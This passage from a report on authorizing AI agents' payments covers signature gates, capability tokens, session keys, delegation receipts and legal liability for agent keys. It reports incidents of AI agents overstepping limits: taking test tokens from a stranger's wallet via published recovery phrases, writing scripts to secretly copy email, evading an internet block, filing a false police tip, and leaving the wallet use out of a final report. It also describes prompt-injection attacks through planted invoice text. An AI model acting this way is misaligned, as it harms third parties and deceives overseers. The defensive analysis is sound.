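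*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a single policy engine that checks where sensitive values came from. If a request passes, the engine issues a signed capability token, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

The agent must declare a purpose, such as paying a bill. A misled model can declare an approved purpose, so it is more useful to check where the payment details came from. The company labels some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as retrieved documents. If the payee's account number appears only in an untrusted source, the engine refuses the payment.

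This would stop the payment to the planted account number in the invoice example. It would also stop a legitimate payment to a new supplier whose account number appears only on its invoice, until somebody added the number to a trusted source. If the company had labeled its supplier list as trusted and a fraudster was already on it, the engine would approve the fraudster's payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say their tools "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source".

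In tests with two public collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentCap reduced the attacks' success rate for both models tested, and to zero for GPT-5.4. Each test was run once. The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal or other anomaly. After three in a row, the score is about 0.27, and the engine cancels all the agent's tokens and isolates it. An attacker who can't steal money might still stop the company from paying its bills by repeatedly leading the agent to make requests that the engine refuses.

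The token fields that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list include the agent, action, purpose and expiry time, but not the payee or amount. The gateway therefore relies on the software that obtained the token to pass on the same payment the engine checked. They count that software among the parts of the system that must be trustworthy.

### Hostile requests with valid signatures

Whichever authorizer a company uses, the signature will be valid for its mistakes as well as its good decisions. Suppose 10,000 requests reach the authorizer in a month, 10 of them are hostile, and the authorizer misses 2% of hostile requests. The expected number of hostile actions with valid signatures is:

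10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per month

That is one every five months on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A stronger signature algorithm would not change this, but other things would:

| Change to the example | Expected hostile actions signed per month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A stronger signature algorithm | 0.2 |
| The authorizer misses 1% of hostile requests | 0.1 |
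| Attackers send 100 hostile requests | 2 |
| A second authorizer, with the same miss rate and independent errors, must also approve | 0.004 |
| Attackers find a request that always passes and send it ten times | 10 |

The concern in the last row is realistic because attackers tend to repeat what works. In Uchibeke's follow-up, attacks from a single session led to 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers.

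The signature still matters in this example. Without a gate that requires a signature, the agent could skip the authorizer, and all 10 hostile requests might go through. The authorizer catches 98% of them, and the signature requirement ensures that every request needs its approval.

A stricter authorizer would miss fewer hostile requests but refuse more honest ones. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the 9,990 honest requests, someone has to review about 100 of them a month, along with roughly 10 hostile ones. About nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, so the reviewer might start to overrule them out of habit.

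### The regress argument and its reply

A company could add another program to check the authorizer's decisions, but that program could make mistakes too. This leads to a general argument that no gate can eliminate trust:

1. A gate that allows some requests and refuses others needs a decision about each one.
2. Each decision depends on information, such as the request, the rules and the supplier's account number.
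3. An attacker who controls all of that information controls the decision, so the gate has to trust some of it.
4. The company can check the information first, but each check is another decision that needs information of its own.
5. The company can carry out only a limited number of checks, so the last one relies on something that nobody has checked.

For example, the authorizer compares the account number on an invoice with the supplier file. An employee confirmed the entry in that file by calling the supplier at a phone number from the company's directory. The company trusts that whoever entered the phone number in the directory entered the right one.

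The company could have two systems check each other, or require votes from several evaluators, so that it doesn't have to trust any one of them completely. It still has to assume that an attacker won't control enough of them at once, but that is a weaker assumption.

The argument seems to prove that some trust always remains, but not that every place to put it is equally good. A company without a gate trusts a language model that reads email from anyone, so anyone who knows the company's email address could redirect a payment. With a good rule engine, the company instead trusts a supplier list and a handful of comparisons, and the people who could redirect a payment are mainly the employees who can edit the list or the rules.

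Moving trust to a smaller, fixed component also makes testing more useful. A tester can try payments of $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001 and learn almost everything about how a $5,000 limit behaves. No comparable set of tests covers every email that an agent might receive. As Uchibeke points out, test results for a model also apply to only one version and expire when the developer retrains it.

Sandia's engineers made a similar trade when they limited the parts that had to behave predictably in an accident to the unique signal's source and the strong link. But an automatic authorizer doesn't fully meet their standard, because no person acts on the particular payment. The deliberate human action came earlier, when somebody wrote the rules.

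The benefit lasts only as long as the agent can't influence the information the rules depend on. Suppose the finance department lets the agent update the supplier list, or adds a rule that approves any invoice the agent has marked as matching a purchase order. The rule engine would be just as small and would still pass all its tests, but an attacker could once again control who gets paid by planting a sentence in an email.

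## Giving an AI its own signing authority

A rule engine can approve payments without giving the agent access to the signing key. Some systems instead give the agent its own key, so the same agent can request a payment and supply the signature that releases it. The company's risk then depends on what its bank will accept based on that signature.

### Four kinds of grant

Suppose the company in the invoice example creates a signing key for its agent and registers the matching public key with its bank. The agent could then have one of four roles:

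1. Sole signer: the agent's signature alone releases any payment from the account.
2. Limited key holder: the agent's signature alone releases a payment, but only to listed payees, up to a set amount and before a set date.
3. Required co-signer: every payment needs both the agent's signature and a finance manager's.
4. Quorum member: the agent and two finance managers have one vote each, and any two votes release a payment.

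An agent in any of these roles can fail in three ways. It can make an ordinary mistake, such as reading $100.00 as $10,000. A sentence planted in text it reads can lead it to pay a fraudster. It can also pursue an aim the company never gave it, for example by renting computers for a project nobody asked for.

| Role | Ordinary mistake | Planted text | Aim nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole signer | The wrong payment goes out | A fraudster can get the whole balance | The agent can spend the whole balance |
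| Limited key holder | The loss stays within the limits | A listed payee can get money it isn't owed | The agent can use up the limits on purpose |
| Required co-signer | The manager may catch it | The manager may catch it | The agent can block payments but can't make one alone |
| Quorum member | Either manager's approval completes it | The fraudster has to mislead only one of two managers | The agent has to persuade only one of two managers |

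Making the agent a required co-signer adds the least risk. If the bank already requires a manager's signature, requiring the agent's as well can't release a payment the bank would otherwise have refused. But managers might check payments less carefully if they assume the agent has already checked them. The agent can also hold up payments by not signing, so the company needs a way to remove the agent's key without the agent's signature.

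Giving an agent a seat in a signing quorum can make bad requests more likely to pass. Suppose a company requires approval from two managers, who each independently miss 1% of bad requests, so 0.01% get through. It then adds the agent as a third voter but still requires only two votes. If a planted sentence makes the agent vote for a bad request and both managers review it, the request passes if either manager misses the problem. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, roughly 200 times the earlier figure. Giving two of the three seats to copies of the same model would be worse, because one planted sentence could win both votes and the request would pass without any manager's approval.

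### Agents that exceed their instructions

Developers have plenty of evidence about mistakes and planted text, but the evidence about agents that go beyond their instructions unprompted is newer. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release in September after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations during cybersecurity tests.

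In incidents like these, the model may have been pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody had allowed, so they don't show that it had an aim of its own. A later case is harder to explain that way. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context, the text it was working from, and never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't sure.

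For a payment gate, the explanation makes little difference. A manager whose signature is required has a chance to stop the agent from making a payment, but if the agent holds the signing key, only its own behavior can prevent the payment.

### A key that is always ready

Giving an agent a signing key it can use at will breaks Sandia's rule against pre-storage, because the system then contains the means to produce the enabling signal.

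When only a manager can sign, a valid signature suggests that a manager approved the payment, but once the agent can sign alone, it shows only that the agent, or something else with access to its key, acted.

Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese-language article, relays OpenAI's account of a case in which a transaction had a valid signature but no approval. On June 26, a research model was trying to install a program on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. It needed test tokens to pay the fees and couldn't get any from the free services. It then tried recovery phrases that people had published online, each of which can recreate a wallet's signing key. After checking 362 addresses, it found a wallet with enough tokens and used them.

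The network accepted the transaction because the signature was valid, although the wallet's owner had not approved it. The model's recorded reasoning had addressed whether this was ethical and concluded that the tokens seemed abandoned and had no real value. They were only test tokens, but the model's final report didn't mention the wallet, and OpenAI didn't discover what had happened until September 25.

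### Deciding in advance

A limited key may seem to avoid this criticism, because someone at the company approved the agent's payments in advance by choosing the payees, the maximum amount and the expiry date.

How far this holds depends on how much the grant leaves the agent to decide. Suppose a manager authorizes a payment of $49 to one software supplier on the first of each month for a year. She has approved twelve exact payments, so the agent has nothing to choose. Suppose instead that she authorizes payments of up to $500 to any of 40 suppliers. Counting in cents, that allows 40 × 50,000 = 2 million different payments. She allowed the agent to make any of them, but the agent picks which one, perhaps because of an email that arrived a week after she gave the authorization.

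Her earlier decision is a real approval if she would accept the worst use of the grant, such as paying the wrong supplier the maximum amount as often as the limits allow. If she assumed the agent would pay only genuine bills, she was relying on its judgment, because the limits don't require bills to be genuine.

Sandia's trajectory subsystems also relied on a decision made in advance, but the flight conditions they sensed had to meet strict requirements. An invoice agent responds to the contents of its inbox, which anyone can send messages to.

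Grants can also loosen over time. *When AI Agents Sign Transactions* (Rav, 2026), a security officer's account, describes a payment agent designed to require human review above $100,000. Through a series of configuration changes, staff let it release payments below $500,000 without review during business hours whenever a confidence score exceeded 85%. Nobody updated the design document. When Rav asked whose authorization a regulator would subpoena if a payment was wrong, nobody could answer. Rav doesn't name the institution, so the account is hard to check. Each change probably seemed reasonable at the time, but the institution could have required a new signature for each one.

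### Session keys and the most an agent can lose

On Ethereum, an owner can give an agent a session key, a temporary signing key that the owner's account accepts only within set limits. *Valid Signature, Wrong Intent* (Antoine, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells a tool for inspecting blockchain records, lists the usual limits: which programs the agent may call, which of their functions it may use, how much it may spend, and when the key expires. The account enforces these limits itself, so a misled agent can't get around them by ignoring an instruction. AP2 offers a similar arrangement for shopping, in which the user approves limits and the agent later signs the purchase.

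A session key's limits apply to each transaction separately. Antoine points out that they can't express a condition such as "make this trade only if the previous step succeeded". An agent that pays invoices would have the same problem with "pay only if the goods arrived". The key would still be valid if the agent skipped that check.

However, the limits do allow the company to calculate the most it could lose. Let *c* be the cap per payment, *r* the number of payments allowed per hour, and *T* the hours from the first bad payment until the bank stops accepting the key. The maximum loss is:

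*L* = *c* × *r* × *T*

With a $500 cap, 20 payments an hour and 6 hours to revocation, this gives 500 × 20 × 6 = $60,000, spread over 120 payments. The calculation is only as good as the limits the bank actually enforces:

| Change to the example | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| The bank doesn't limit the rate, and the agent pays once a second | $10.8 million |
| The agent gives five sub-agents their own keys with the same limits | $360,000 |
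| Nobody notices for 91 days | $21.84 million |
| The key also has a lifetime cap of $5,000 | $5,000 |

Antoine says the sub-agent problem is unsolved for session keys. If an agent with a $100 daily limit hires another agent with its own $100 limit, nothing makes the two share a budget.

The time to revocation is the hardest number to predict. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on September 20, when an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In the example, a delay of 2.75 hours would allow 55 payments, or $27,500. The 91 days in the table is how long OpenAI took to discover the Sepolia transaction.

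A lifetime cap is therefore safer than relying on a quick response, because it holds even if nobody notices the theft. A daily cap helps too, although a theft that spans midnight can use two days' limits. The company could also keep only $5,000 in the account the key controls, which would limit the loss as long as the bank doesn't allow overdrafts.

### Effects without a maximum loss

This kind of limit works well for money because losses add up in a common unit. A company can decide whether it could afford to lose $60,000, insure against that loss, and perhaps recover some of the money from the payees.

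The formula requires a maximum loss per action, and many actions don't have one. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), a brief report on a small news site, Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its agents had taken two such actions, sending a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and submitting a federal form after being told not to. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented either action, and a limit of one form per day wouldn't have stopped the form, because a single submission did the harm.

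Revoking an agent's key also doesn't retrieve a confidential email it has already sent to an outsider. A software release can reach thousands of computers before anyone objects, even if the agent spends no money on it.

The company could require a person's signature for each action of this kind. It could also make the action reversible at first. For example, a "delete" command could hide files for 30 days before erasing them, and a new release could go to 1% of users on the first day. Revoking the agent's key and canceling its pending actions during that time would limit the damage. The agent must not be able to shorten the waiting period, or it could make the action irreversible again.

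### Delegation receipts

Two recent proposals try to make an advance decision explicit by having a person sign the limits. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes one of them. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. It was due to expire on November 22, 2026. Nelson is affiliated with Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol.

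The protocol is mainly meant for cases where one company, the operator, runs an agent on behalf of a user. It works like this:

1. The operator shows the user its instructions to the agent, a list of permitted and forbidden actions, and a time window.
2. The user signs a receipt that contains the limits and a hash of the instructions.
3. An append-only log records the receipt and gives it a timestamp. The agent can't start until this happens.
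4. Before each action, the agent's software checks that the receipt is still valid, that it permits the action, and that the operator's current instructions match the hash.

If the operator later rewrites the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the agent has to stop. An agent can pass another agent only a smaller set of permissions than it has. Nelson requires the first receipt in any such chain to carry the user's own signature. If an agent or operator could create that receipt, it could authorize itself, which would defeat the protocol. Sandia's ban on pre-storage rests on much the same reasoning.

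Under this protocol, the agent does sign the log entries that record its actions. These signatures support later investigations without giving the agent any extra power.

Nelson acknowledges that what a user permits can differ from what they intend. Someone who permits an agent to "write to calendar" may not expect it to delete every existing event. The draft forbids vague descriptions in the list of permitted actions, but a precise permission can still be too broad.

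The protection against planted text is also incomplete. A receipt can list the sources that may direct the agent, such as the user but not retrieved documents. The software then rejects any action labeled as coming from another source, but it lets unlabeled actions through. Labeling an action correctly also requires determining which source led the model to act, which is hard because the model reads all its input as one stream.

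The checks run on the agent's side, and Nelson notes that a compromised runtime could ask for permission, receive it and then do something else. The proposed remedy is to run the agent in protected hardware and have the operating system check a signed token, but the protocol's standard version doesn't require that hardware. For payments, having the bank check the receipt itself would be a better safeguard.

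The draft recommends that verifiers in live systems check every 60 seconds for receipts that users have revoked. At 20 payments an hour, usually no more than one payment would go through between the revocation and the next check. Nearly all of the six hours in the example would pass before anyone noticed the problem.

### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a similar signed document, called a mandate, and puts the check outside the agent. All tool calls go through a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, and the tools accept connections only from that proxy. The proxy applies its rules without using a language model.

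A mandate names the person or organization that grants it, the agent that receives it, the permitted tools and the limits on each. It also puts each permission in one of three classes. For the invoice agent, a finance manager might sign these:

- "Auto" for payments to listed suppliers of up to $500 each and $2,000 in total. The proxy lets them through immediately.
- "Confirm" for larger payments to those suppliers. The proxy holds each one until a person approves it.
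- "Forbid" for changes to the supplier list. The proxy refuses them and records the attempt.

The proxy rejects anything that the mandate doesn't mention. If the agent delegates a task, the new mandate can only be narrower, and "confirm" can't become "auto". The design still leaves open how spending totals should work across several agents.

Racioppi models the mandate on a contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts for another. The mandate is meant to give companies evidence they can use under European law. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic records and allow effective human oversight. Under Mandato, the signed document records who decided that a type of action could run unattended. If that person signs with a qualified electronic signature, which has special legal status in the EU, they would find it hard to deny the decision later.

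This would have answered Rav's question about whom a regulator should subpoena. But a record of who permitted unattended payments doesn't mean anyone oversees them. A manager could sign a mandate that marks everything "auto" and never look at it again. According to Racioppi, a compromised agent can at worst do everything the mandate allows, so the manager should calculate the total it could spend before signing.

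The paper appeared while Racioppi was still building the system, and it reports no test results. It also acknowledges that courts haven't settled whether this kind of mandate counts as a legal delegation.

### What an agent's key is good for

The risks of signing authority don't justify denying agents keys altogether, because the common alternative is to let an agent use a person's login. If the invoice agent uses the finance manager's login, the bank's records show her name on every payment it makes, including those she never saw. Canceling the login to stop the agent also locks her out. And if the bank asks her to approve large payments, the agent may be able to approve its own requests as her.

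A separate key for each agent fixes these problems. The bank can tell the agent's requests from the manager's, and the company can revoke one agent's key without affecting anyone else. The records also don't depend on the agent's honesty, and an agent's report can leave out something as important as a stranger's wallet. But a key can't prove which model was running or that no malicious program in the same runtime used it.

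The company can have these benefits without letting the agent release money. It could require the agent to sign each request and a separate authorizer to sign the approval, with the bank checking both. The agent's signature would identify where the request came from. The manager could keep a way to pay bills without the agent, so that a broken agent couldn't stop all payments.

### Keys and legal responsibility

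Agent keys could also help determine who pays for harm. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Evgeny Zaretskov, group chief security officer at the software company SOFTSWISS, says that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent". The company decided what authority to give the agent. Accountability is fairly clear when one company runs one agent, but less clear when agents from several companies work together and some exist for only a few minutes.

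*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity for this situation, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities.

An AI manager would hold the A-corp's owner key. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's if it carried a valid credential from that key. The manager could also issue limited tokens to other AI systems. For example, one copy of a model might get a token for purchases of up to $100, and another might get a token that only allows it to view network settings. A bank would check the token without having to know whether two copies count as the same AI. After an incident, investigators could trace the token to the owner key and then to the human owners.

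In the terms used above, the AI manager is a sole signer. The proposal uses its signature only to identify whose key authorized an action, which is easier than showing that a person approved it. This would help a victim who needs somebody to sue, but it wouldn't stop a bad payment. An A-corp also couldn't defend itself by arguing that one of its AI systems had exceeded its authority.

Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing assets to make AI managers careful, because an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals. That threat might deter a model pursuing its own aim. It would probably do less to prevent errors caused by misread invoices or planted sentences, because an agent that mistakes a fraudulent bill for a real one has no reason to expect a penalty.

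Compensation is also uncertain. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. If an A-corp with $60,000 in assets caused $1 million in harm, its victims could recover at most 6% of their losses from it. They could seek the rest from the owners if, for example, the owners had given the A-corp too little money for its activities. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be aggressive in such cases. A law could instead require each A-corp to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the most harm it could do with its key. That amount could be calculated for a key that can only authorize capped payments, but it would be mostly guesswork for one that can be used to publish software or file police reports.
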